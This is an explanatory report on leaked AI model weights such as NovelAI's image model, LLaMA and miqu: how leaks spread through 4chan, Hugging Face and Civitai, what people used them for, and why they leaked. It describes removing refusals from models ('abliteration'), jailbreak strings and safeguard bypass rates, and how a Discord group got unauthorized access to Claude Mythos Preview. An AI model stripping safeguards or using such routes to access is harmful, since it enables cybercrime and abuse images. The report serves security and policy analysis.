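The maker of *OrangeMixs* credits testing by many "Anons" (anonymous users) and a "cookbook" from /hdg/, a standing thread on 4chan. The settings for two sample pictures still include 31337, the value that made the web program work more like NovelAI's service. The collection's page lists a licence that waives all copyright, but the maker could not waive any rights that belonged to NovelAI.

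Many makers kept no such records. In the discussion *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user asked the maker of another model whether it contained NovelAI's leaked weights. The maker replied that it might. They had forgotten which models they had merged, and promised to avoid leaked ones in the next update.

A model's name doesn't reliably show who made it or what it contains. Models called Anything V4.0 and V4.5 appeared in early 2023, but the creator of Anything V3 disowned both, called them extremely poor, and recommended AbyssOrangeMix2, which contains V3. On the page for xyn-ai's *anything-v4.0*, an anonymous user has alleged, without public proof, that the model includes NovelAI's leaked model. By 2025, the question was getting little attention. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), an academic study, listed V4.0 and V4.5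 among its test models alongside official releases from Stability AI.

People are still repackaging the Anything models. latentdivergence's *anything-v5-int8-onnx* shrinks V5 from about 4.1 GB to 1.3 GB so that it fits in a phone's memory. Another conversion, *Anything V5 (MNN)*, comes with a warning that its source was a third party's repackaging, so commercial users should check the origin themselves. On Replicate, a company that runs models for a fee, cjwbw's *anything-v3-better-vae* has had 3.5 million runs. One person can account for thousands of runs, but the model clearly reached well beyond the forums.

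### How users traced miqu

Everybody knew who had made the leaked NovelAI model, and the difficulty was tracking the models derived from it, but miqu was a strong model with no named developer. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that the first clue to its origin came from the uploader's Hugging Face page, which showed that miqu used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. A prompt format is the arrangement of markers that separates a user's question from the model's answer. The clue was weak because many hobbyists had trained models from Mistral's open-weight ones and kept the format.

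Users then benchmarked the model. Second State's *miqu-1-70b* quotes someone who found it scored just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversation, and asked whether it was a real leak. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that it matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most of the community's tests. On one benchmark it beat every model except GPT-4. These results narrowed down who might have made the model, because few hobbyists could have built one that good.

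High scores could not show where the model came from, though, because a model distilled from Mistral Medium's answers would also have scored well and sounded like Mistral's. *miqu-1-70b*, an automated digest of conversations on Discord and elsewhere, records three competing explanations: a leak of Mistral Medium, a model distilled from it, and a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2. Some people suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, because it had recently released Mixtral as a torrent.

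The Llama 2 theory was also partly right, since Mensch said Mistral had started from Meta's weights. Users had identified Mistral within a few days from clues that anyone with the files could check.

### What each site contributes

4chan provides a ready audience for models but stores very little. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan threads about sexual deepfakes, collected the models users shared from outside repositories by following links in the threads and in guides. The study found that the fine-tuned models overwhelmingly depicted female celebrities and were hard to remove permanently from the internet.

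Reddit and Discord suit testing because they have accounts and longer conversations. r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home, is named after Meta's model, and its members were discussing miqu's origin before Mistral confirmed it. Discord chats move faster but are hard to search from outside. How the forums divide the work varies with the subject. In the communities that *It Takes a Forum* compared, 4chan users mostly discussed downloadable models and ways around the safeguards of commercial ones. Reddit users more often shared commercial tools, and people promoting those tools did most of the sharing.

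Hugging Face and Civitai store models and let users search for them. Civitai, which launched in 2022, specialises in image models. Wagner and Cetinic, in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), collected its records up to January 2025 and found 231,252 models. Only 9,948 were standalone checkpoints, and the other 221,304 were adapters. Hobbyists therefore mostly publish small changes to a few base models, so one leaked base model can support many adapters.

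Wagner and Cetinic also collected data on 40,630,560 images. The records often identify the model used to make a picture, so a visitor who likes the picture can go straight to the model's download. Creators on Civitai can also label their models with searchable tags. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) used the "Celebrity" tag to find models of real people, and counted 10,191 variants of Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux model within its scope on Civitai.

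*Civiverse* (2024) found that users posted about 13,400 images a day to the site in September 2023 and more than 120,000 on a single day in June 2024. None of these studies counted leaked models or their descendants, so they show the size of the distribution system but not what share of it comes from leaks.

Criminal markets seem to contribute little, probably because it is hard to sell something that is free elsewhere. The creator of Anything V3 complains in *Anything ink* that people sold the model to novices in ready-made bundles, which suggests the buyers were paying for convenience. The evidence that criminals sell access to hosted models, as in the Fireworks case, is much better.

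### How anonymous are 4chan's users?

On 14 April 2025, 4chan went offline after a hacker broke into its systems. Users of Soyjak, a rival imageboard founded by people who had left 4chan, claimed responsibility. One of them wrote that the hacker had been in the systems for over a year, according to ACS's *4chan allegedly hacked by rival website* (2025). 404 Media's *4chan is down following what looks to be a major hack* (2025) reports that the hackers claimed to have the site's code and moderators' email addresses and internal messages. A volunteer who helps moderate 4chan said the data looked real, according to FOX 29's *Is 4chan gone?* (2025).

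The breach drew attention to how much information 4chan holds about people who post anonymously. Clark explains in *4chan Forum Hacked and Internal Data Leaked* that full moderators can see users' internet addresses, unlike the junior volunteers, called janitors, who can delete posts. This means 4chan records those addresses, so its users are anonymous to each other but not to senior staff, anyone who breaks into the site, or a court that can order the company to hand over its records.

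It is less clear how many ordinary users the breach exposed. Lyons, in The Register, reported a claim that users' IP addresses had leaked but could not confirm it. TechNadu's *Image Board 4chan Alleged Hack Leaks Source Code Online* mentions reports that the data included personal information about people who pay for a 4chan Pass. An IP address identifies a connection, which may belong to a household or a privacy service, so even a full list would not identify every poster.

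The 4chan breach is not known to have identified anyone who leaked a model. Llamanon had posted two years earlier, and 4chan may not have kept the records that long. The site later came back online.

### Does 4chan cause leaks?

The leakers of LLaMA and miqu got the weights through approved recipients, not through 4chan. It is less clear whether a 4chan user stole NovelAI's model. Analytics India Magazine reported that one had extracted it through a weakness involving GitHub, but NovelAI did not identify the intruder, who may have come from outside the forum and posted the files there afterwards.

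Leaked models can also spread without 4chan. Miqudev put miqu on Hugging Face, where anyone could have downloaded it before it was linked on 4chan. Anything V3 spread from a Chinese storage service without its creator's knowledge. When a user asked Hugging Face to remove miqu, in a discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*, one person replied that they were sharing it by torrent and another promised to upload it again.

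4chan probably made miqu spread faster. The Decoder reports that the model quickly attracted attention after the link appeared there. But the upload and the link came on the same day, possibly from the same person, so nobody can separate their effects. A waiting audience might also encourage someone who already has the weights to leak them, although no study has measured this. Developers can learn of a leak early by watching these threads.

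## What have leaked models been used for?

People have used leaked models mainly for hobby projects, research and sexual images. There is no public record of the flood of AI-written spam that some experts predicted when LLaMA leaked, although nobody could see most of what people did with the model at home.

### The predictions of March 2023

After LLaMA leaked, security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people in a tweet to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing" (quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*). CyberScoop also thought LLaMA was well able to produce spam and disinformation, but that training it for other harmful tasks would take a fair amount of skill. Three months later, two US senators also raised fears of malware, privacy violations and harassment in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023).

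Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, doubted that a wave of misuse was coming. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023), they wrote that people had been able to download fairly capable models such as GPT-J for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use except a research study. They thought it unlikely that criminals were misusing models unnoticed, because so many careless uses had come to light, such as the error-filled investment advice on the news site CNET. But phishing emails are harder to trace than articles published under CNET's name, because they don't show which model wrote them.

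Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that cheap text doesn't help spammers much, since their main difficulty is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. Some spammers deliberately make their messages less convincing, so that anyone who replies is likely to be an easy victim. This is a good argument about bulk spam but a weaker one about the personalised kind that Ladish expected. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves thought personalised conversation was probably the biggest threat from language models in both fraud and disinformation.

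One proposed test was that people should rethink the risk if no reports of malicious use had appeared after a few months. LLaMA seems to have passed, because the harm reported in those months was mostly offensive chatbots, and no large spam or phishing campaign is publicly known to have used the model. The test is weak, though, because a criminal who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer.

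Some of the predicted misuse later occurred on hosted models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers scams, influence operations and hacking by people who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could detect these operations because they ran on its service.

### Hateful chatbots and sexual images

In March 2023 Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer who works in information security, connected LLaMA to a Discord chatbot he named BasedGPT. More than 350 people joined his Discord server, where they could use the model without having the weights. According to Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot*, the bot defended a racial slur and, at a user's request, listed the "worst" ethnic groups. When Vice asked who had won the Second World War, it replied with an eight-digit number and some facts about the war's length. Meta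 had trained LLaMA to continue text, so it had not learned to answer questions reliably or to refuse them.

BasedGPT may not have depended on the leak. Vice assumed that it did, but *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately. Shawn Presser examined a screenshot of the bot's settings for Vice and said only that the model was probably LLaMA. Ortega published the bot's code, which anyone with the leaked weights could use to make another.

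Other hateful chatbots appeared on 4chan. Siegel (2023), in *'RedPilled AI'*, describes screenshots in which altered versions of LLaMA repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories, and estimates that users produced these versions within two weeks of the leak. Users also made characters based on racial and political stereotypes, and bots that wrote violent sexual stories. The link to LLaMA is plausible but rests on the users' own posts, and a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the text. Some of the characters ran on Character.AI, a public chatbot service, so their makers didn't need leaked weights. Siegel worries that such bots could radicalise people but gives no example of this happening.

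The evidence linking leaked models to a particular use is strongest for sexual images. The maker of AbyssOrangeMix2 listed NovelAI's leaked files in the recipe for the model's sexual-image version, so everyone who makes pictures with that version is using leaked weights. We can't tell from the recipe how many pictures people have made with that version, or whether any show real people.

The most serious abuse mainly involves models that developers chose to publish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users saved thousands of models that Civitai was about to ban by uploading them to Hugging Face. Some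 of these may be based on NovelAI's model, but that is only an assumption.

People who want to make such images have plenty of other tools. In June 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven undressed her on request, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

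### LLaMA on laptops and in laboratories

Meta had written its LLaMA code for data-centre GPUs. Georgi Gerganov's llama.cpp could run the model on an ordinary processor. Its 4-bit weights made the model smaller, and also faster because a computer has to read almost all the weights from memory for every token it produces. With the smallest LLaMA, a laptop that reads 100 GB a second can produce at most about 7 tokens a second at 16 bits per weight, but nearly 30 at 4 bits.

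The llama.cpp program came without weights. Researchers with Meta's approval could use it, but most early users presumably had the leaked weights. Developers later extended llama.cpp to many other models, and it is still a common way to run open-weight models at home.

Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training LLaMA to follow instructions, using 52,000 examples from OpenAI's model. The examples and training together cost less than $600. The researchers published the examples and the code but held back the weights while they talked to Meta about releasing them. *Runaway LLaMA* calls it ironic that careful researchers would respect Meta's terms while bad actors used the leak. Within days, a hobbyist project called Alpaca-LoRA offered a way to repeat the training on one consumer graphics card, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could make a close equivalent of Alpaca.

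Researchers at Berkeley and other universities made the chatbot Vicuna by training LLaMA on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. To comply with LLaMA's licence, they at first published only the difference between their weights and Meta's. If a weight was 0.040 in LLaMA and 0.043 in Vicuna, their file contained 0.003. The file was useless without LLaMA, but people could add it to a leaked copy as easily as to an approved one.

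In July 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues used Vicuna for safety research, finding strings of text that made chatbots answer harmful requests. Their method needs the weights, because it calculates how each change to the string would affect the answer. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other hosted models, whose weights the researchers did not have.

University researchers could have done most of this work without a leak, since they could apply to Meta for the weights. The leak mainly helped hobbyists and others whom Meta would probably have turned down. It gave them a head start of about four and a half months before Meta published Llama 2.

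### How much harm does a leak add?

The marginal risk of a leak is the harm it enables beyond what people could already do without it. Suppose criminals send a million phishing emails a month using free models, and 1,010,000 after a better model leaks. The leak adds only 10,000 emails a month, even if the criminals now write every email with the leaked model. The extra harm largely ends when a developer releases an equally good model for free.

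The LLaMA leak in 2023 probably added little to the risk from models that were already available. Kapoor and Narayanan called models such as GPT-J only slightly less capable than LLaMA. This understated the gap, because GPT-J has 6 billion weights and performed about as well as a version of GPT-3 of similar size, while even LLaMA's 13-billion-weight version usually beat the full GPT-3. But writing a passable spam email doesn't take a very good model. Criminals could also use hosted models, whose filters researchers had already bypassed to produce misinformation.

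Stable Diffusion was already public when NovelAI's model leaked, and hobbyists were training it on whatever pictures they liked. The leaked model let them make better anime pictures, including sexual ones, sooner than they otherwise would have.

### Removing a model's safeguards

Leading closed models have safeguards that the first LLaMA lacked, but a leaked copy would keep only those built into the weights, mainly the training to refuse harmful requests. People with the weights can now easily undo that training.

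The usual method for removing a model's refusals is called abliteration. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces it to a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses. Someone with the weights can edit out that part and leave most of the model's abilities intact. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that this used to take an expert, but free software now does it automatically, in as little as a few minutes for some models.

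In May 2026, Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker reports more than 6,500 in July under three labels for models without safeguards, and CBS News later found more than 8,000 by searching for "abliterated". These counts are rough because people upload the same altered model in different sizes, and some models without safeguards don't carry the label. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of such models in cybercrime, gives the example of Nous-Capybara, which looks like an ordinary chatbot. Its makers started with a model that had no safeguards and trained it on examples with the refusals removed.

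Many people want these models for harmless reasons, such as avoiding pointless refusals. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal programs, told Stokel-Walker that the program simply turns a model into "an answering machine". Nearly all the altered models are presumably versions of open-weight models, but the same editing would work on a leaked one.

Tests on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in August 2026, suggest that refusal training would do little to slow an attacker. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. They also abliterated GLM-5.3 (altered it to remove its refusals), and the altered version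 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that this version could still do most of its normal tasks.

### What would a leak of a leading model add today?

How much a leak helps attackers depends on which model leaks and when. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could write working exploits, programs that use a flaw in other software to break in. Kumari reports that Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts on known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, while GLM-5.3, which can be downloaded, succeeded in 50. A leak of Mythos Preview in April would have given attackers this ability about four months before they could get it from a downloadable model. A leak in November would add little, at least for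 this kind of work.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had reasons to stress the danger, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. CAISI put it about four months behind the leading US systems.

A leak of a newer model would add more to what attackers can do. Irregular, a company that tests AI security, had GLM-5.3 attempt 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

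The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and a 32-step attack on it, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time, got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly finished the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder. Across all its cyber tests, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders use that time to fix their systems, and they would lose it if a leading closed model leaked.

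Attackers would also need hardware. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that an altered model as large as GLM-5.3 takes enormous computing power to run. A model that fills a terabyte needs at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Criminal groups and governments can rent or buy that many, but most 4chan users can't.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects criminals to benefit from running capable models privately. Open weights already allow this, and a leak would make it possible with the strongest models too.

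The marginal risk in biology is harder to estimate. CBS News notes that the biological misuse of Claude came to light partly because Anthropic runs the model itself. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than US models do. But whether a model answers such questions doesn't show how useful its answers would be to someone making a weapon. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

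### Does a harmless leak mean the next one will be harmless?

Some people think the danger is exaggerated even for the strongest models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without causing a catastrophe. But OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on its own servers, where it could filter requests and close accounts, so the launch is poor evidence of what a leak would do. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the dispute about restricting Mythos moot. GLM-5.3 largely proved him right about Mythos Preview within two months, though stronger closed models had appeared by then.

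LLaMA's small marginal risk is weak evidence about the next model, because abilities can jump between models. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview's exploit writing as a step change from earlier frontier models. A leak just after such a jump would give attackers abilities they couldn't get elsewhere. AISI likewise cautions that its four-to-seven-month gap doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

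Small marginal risks can also add up. If each newly released or leaked model is only slightly more dangerous than the best one already freely available, it adds little risk by itself but raises the baseline for the next comparison. After ten such steps, attackers could have far more capable tools.

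## Why do people leak and share models?

People who share leaked models mostly cite curiosity, the fun of pulling it off and a belief that the technology should be free. The people who first post the weights have said far less about their reasons. Criminals and spies have other motives and usually have good reasons to keep stolen models secret.

### The people who first post the weights

Nobody who leaked LLaMA, NovelAI's models or miqu is known to have publicly explained why, so their motives can only be inferred. The closest thing to evidence is Mensch's description of the miqu leaker as "over-enthusiastic", which suggests the leaker wanted to show off a good model rather than hurt Mistral. But the leaker worked for one of Mistral's customers, so Mensch had a reason to play the incident down.

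People who hide their identity may still leak models to gain standing among their peers. Most people on 4chan post without a name, but LLaMA's leaker entered one, and miqu's uploader chose an account name based on the model's. Any credit would go to the pseudonym, but the person behind it could still enjoy the replies.

The leakers may also have believed that models should be free. Whoever added the torrent to Meta's GitHub project seemed to be mocking the application process, which suggests that some people resented having to apply. Nobody knows whether llamanon was one of them.

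Money is a poor explanation for the public leaks. Uploaders earn nothing from a torrent, and none of the six leakers is known to have asked for payment.

Carelessness probably mattered too. A leaker who had thought hard about the risk would have removed the download link that Presser found in the LLaMA files.

### The people who keep copies available

Presser gave the fullest first-hand account of why someone spreads a leaked model. In the transcript he published as shawwn, he explains that he wanted to try LLaMA and was too impatient to wait for the torrent, so he found a faster link. Meta disabled that link at about two in the morning, while he was at a party with friends. He found the idea of restoring access "too enticing" and ran to the basement to set up his own copy. He assumed that thousands of downloads followed, which he called "very gratifying".

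Presser also thought he was doing some good. He had helped start EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, and knew how hard that work was without a company's resources. He expected the technology's benefits to outweigh its harms by at least ten to one. He gave the interview within days of the leak, so he had little time to revise his reasons, though he knew he was talking to a reporter.

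The Hugging Face users who wanted miqu to stay online gave similar reasons. One of them, in the discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, called keeping it there "a digital middle finger" to the idea of locking such technology in a corporate vault. The user also praised open access to knowledge and the thrill of having something that seemed to come from a cyberpunk novel. It is hard to tell how serious the comment was, because another reply there is an obvious parody of romantic fiction written by a chatbot.

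The user who asked for miqu's removal also cared about openness. The user argued that Mistral had already given the community several models, and that tolerating the leak would set a precedent that discouraged other organisations from contributing. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a leak would help openness.

Sharing a leaked model also feels less serious than leaking it, because each person can reason that the weights are already public and one more copy changes nothing. A single copy does make almost no difference when there are many others, but the model stays available only because many people reason this way.

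### The people who want to use the model

Many users want to see what a new model can do. Presser spent a couple of hours getting LLaMA to produce facts about *Star Trek*, and most were right. He also looked forward to a chatbot on his own laptop that would read his emails, book doctor's appointments and deal with his phone company. He said it would be "all yours, rather than one company's".

Some users want models without content filters. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered to stop refusing requests, which is good evidence of this demand but doesn't show that it drove the best-known leaks. LLaMA had no filtered public version to avoid, and NovelAI already let its subscribers make sexual images.

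Avoiding a fee is a more likely reason to want NovelAI's model, because the company charged at least $10 a month and anyone with a suitable graphics card could run the leaked copy for the price of the electricity. This is also an inference from the prices, and no users are known to have said it. Running a larger model saves less money. Presser said renting an A100, which he said could run the largest LLaMA, cost about $2 an hour, so ten hours would cost as much as a month of ChatGPT's $20 subscription.

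Criminals have further reasons to avoid a developer's own service. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model. It received more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*. Most came from people looking for models to use, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings. Symantec points out that attackers who use a stranger's model stay anonymous, avoid account bans and make the owner pay. Leaked weights would also let them avoid bans, but they would have to find their own hardware.

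### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let only a limited number of companies test Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. A handful of people in a private online group started using it the same day. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

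The group met in a Discord channel devoted to unreleased models. According to the article, as excerpted on Slashdot, its members used bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that Anthropic and other developers had left exposed. One member had evaluated Anthropic's models as a contractor for another company and still had permission to use some of them. The group guessed the new model's online location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier ones. It knew the format because of a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI developers train their models.

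Bloomberg's source said the members wanted to play with new models, not cause damage. They used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites and avoided cybersecurity work. The source also claimed the members could use several other unreleased Anthropic models.

Much of this depends on one anonymous person who had an interest in making the group look harmless. Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) quotes Bloomberg as reporting that this person backed up the claim of access with screenshots and a live demonstration. The evidence about motives is weaker. The source said the group chose dull tasks partly to avoid detection, so those tasks reveal little about what its members would have done if nobody had been watching.

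Anthropic said it was investigating access through an outside vendor's systems. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports no sign that the access went further or that anyone had compromised Anthropic's own systems. Some headlines called the incident a leak, but the group could only use the model, and there is no report that any weights left the company.

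The group may have kept quiet for two weeks because hosted access lasts only until the developer notices, and publicity makes that more likely. But a person who posts weights still has a working copy afterwards.

### Why thieves usually keep weights secret

A person who wants admiration or free models for everyone has to publish the weights. Publishing would usually defeat the purpose of a thief who wants money or an advantage over rivals. Someone might pay a great deal for a model that only its developer has, but not once anyone can download it. Even a private sale is risky for the seller, because the buyer can resell or post the weights, and the price then collapses.

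Spy agencies and competing companies that steal weights have the same reasons to keep them secret. Publishing the weights would give them to the thief's own rivals and alert the developer, who may then find and close the route the thief hoped to reuse for the next model.

Possible exceptions are a blackmailer who publishes the weights after the developer refuses to pay, and a hostile government that publishes them to ruin a company's business. Neither motive is known to have caused any public leak.

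Google's threat researchers have found attackers targeting companies' private models, source code, prompts and research, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous*. One is a Chinese espionage group that Google calls UNC6508. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli account of the same report, describes how the group steals AI research from universities, medical institutions and defence organisations in North America. The group also installs freely available models on its victims' cloud computers, which, like the theft, works best when the victim doesn't notice. Running models there costs the group nothing and hides its requests from commercial AI services.

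Companies that want the abilities of a competitor's model may not need its weights, because they can distill the model instead. They have nothing to gain by announcing that they did so. Google Cloud regards distilling its Gemini models without permission as a form of intellectual property theft.

### The trade in stolen access

Criminals who want money from AI mostly sell access to models. Google's researchers found underground sellers offering access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report summarised by the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account.

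Other sellers charge more. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes discounts that sometimes reach 70% to 90%. Okta sells login security, so it benefits when companies worry about stolen accounts, but its figures fit Google's. According to SecurityBrief US, Google also found that average prices for AI accounts had more than doubled during 2026.

Some buyers want lower prices, and others can't buy access legally. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* reports that many are in China, where Anthropic's and OpenAI's services are unavailable.

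Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a supply chain in which one group breaks into companies and another collects the stolen keys and sells subscriptions. One service charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. Google thinks the service can make a profit only by using stolen keys.

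One of that service's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. The service would need more than 16,000 customers paying for a month to earn that much, so the victims lose far more than the criminals earn. The service has also announced several outages, probably because victims found the break-ins and cancelled the keys.

Those outages inconvenience the seller but also keep customers paying, whereas a buyer of weights would need the seller only once. Stolen access also includes the hardware to run the model. Google considers the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026).

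### The leaker's choice

The decision to post weights can be put as a simple comparison. A person has reason to leak if

B > p × C

where B is what leaking is worth to them, p is the chance they see of the developer identifying them, and C is what they would lose if it did.

Suppose a researcher values the satisfaction of leaking a model at $1,000 and expects that exposure would cost $100,000 in legal bills and lost work. If the researcher sees a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $5,000, so leaking isn't worth it. At 0.5%, the expected loss is $500, so the researcher leaks. The break-even point is a 1% chance of exposure.

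Few people would do this sum, and the numbers are invented, but it helps explain why a harsh licence may not deter anyone. A large penalty has little effect on a person who thinks the developer will never find them. No developer has publicly named the person behind any of the six leaks, which gives would-be leakers some reassurance. Developers may have punished some of them privately, but secret penalties don't deter other people.

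Weights can leak even if most people who have them would decide against leaking them. If 1,000 people have copies and 999 would never post them, the last one can still give the model to everybody. That person is likely to be more devoted to openness than the others, more confident of escaping notice, or more careless. After a leak, one person can likewise keep the model spreading, because those who disapprove can delete only their own copies.

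David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, applied this reasoning to Mythos. Anthropic had chosen only about 40 companies, but he pointed out that thousands of people there probably had access. "It was bound to happen," he said in Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026).

### Why are there no known public leaks of leading closed models?

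One willing person may be enough to leak a model, yet nobody has publicly posted the weights of GPT-4, Claude or a comparable closed model. One possible explanation is that people have stolen such weights and kept them. The more valuable a model is, the more a thief loses by giving it away, so public leaks should mostly involve models with less value as secrets. The known cases roughly fit. Meta wasn't selling LLaMA, miqu was an old model, and Stability AI was about to release Stable Diffusion anyway. NovelAI's model is the clearest exception, because customers were paying for it.

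The rival explanation is better security and fewer copies. A leaker must be able to copy the weights as well as willing to post them, and far fewer people can copy them if the developer never sends them to outside researchers or customers. Those who can are mostly employees with well-paid jobs to lose, and the company presumably logs what they do, so both p and C in the comparison above are high.

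The Mythos case gives this second explanation some support. At least one person with legitimate access to Anthropic's models was willing to break the rules, and a group of enthusiasts was eager to benefit. As far as anyone knows, they still got only the use of the model, not its weights. So a shortage of willing people can't be the only reason the weights haven't appeared on a forum, though nobody knows whether this group would have posted them.

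Lindner said that if a random Discord group could get in, "it's already been breached by China". Daring Fireball asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not got in too. Neither offered evidence that an agency had, though they are right that one would have more resources than a few hobbyists and could recruit its own contractor. Using a model through a contractor's account is also very different from copying its weights.

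If someone posted a leading closed model, it would prove that at least one person could get the weights out. Another year without such a leak could mean that security is good, or that someone has stolen the weights and kept the theft secret.

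## What does a developer gain or lose when its weights become public?

A developer that sells access to a model has the most to lose when the weights become public, because people can run the model without paying. A developer that earns money in other ways may gain more than it loses, since outsiders improve the model for free and get used to the developer's tools. A leak can bring some of the same gains as a deliberate release, but the developer doesn't choose the date, the version or the licence.

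### Lost sales and delays

NovelAI's leak was the most likely of the six to reduce the developer's sales, because the company was already charging for the model. NovelAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists subscriptions at $10, $15 and $25 a month and says the company has no plans for a free version, although the leak created one. If NovelAI lost 1,000 subscribers at the lowest price because of the leak, its revenue would fall by $120,000 a year. NovelAI has not published a figure for its losses, and the number of downloads would be a poor guide to them because many people who used the leaked copy would never have subscribed.

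The company stayed in business and trained several more models. According to NovelAI's *Image Generation Models*, a guide for subscribers, the latest one, V5, took 268,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, that comes to about $1.07 million, or what nearly 9,000 people pay for a year of the cheapest subscription. If V5 leaked on launch day, it would have to compete with a free copy before NovelAI had earned back any of this money.

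Leaks can also delay a developer's work. Somebody reposted version 1.0 of Illustrious, a family of anime image models, on Hugging Face while its developers were charging for it. In *Hello, this is author of Illustrious series*, a reply on the reposter's page, AngelBottomless wrote that training had cost a lot of money and that the team still planned to publish its models officially. AngelBottomless added that earlier leaks of a test version had delayed the work by several months.

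The reply won little sympathy. One user pointed out that the team had itself taken its training material without permission. Another advised it to follow NovelAI's example and sell pictures through its own website instead of selling the model as a download. This is sensible advice because customers can't pass on a model file they never receive. The service also includes the hardware to run the model, which may be why people kept paying NovelAI after its model leaked.

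### The political cost of LLaMA

Politicians may blame a developer for what people do with a leaked model, even though the developer no longer controls it. In a letter of 6 June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and senior Republican of a subcommittee on privacy and technology, criticised the "seemingly minimal protections" around LLaMA's release. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread and appeared not to have assessed the risk properly. As an example of the danger, they said that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money.

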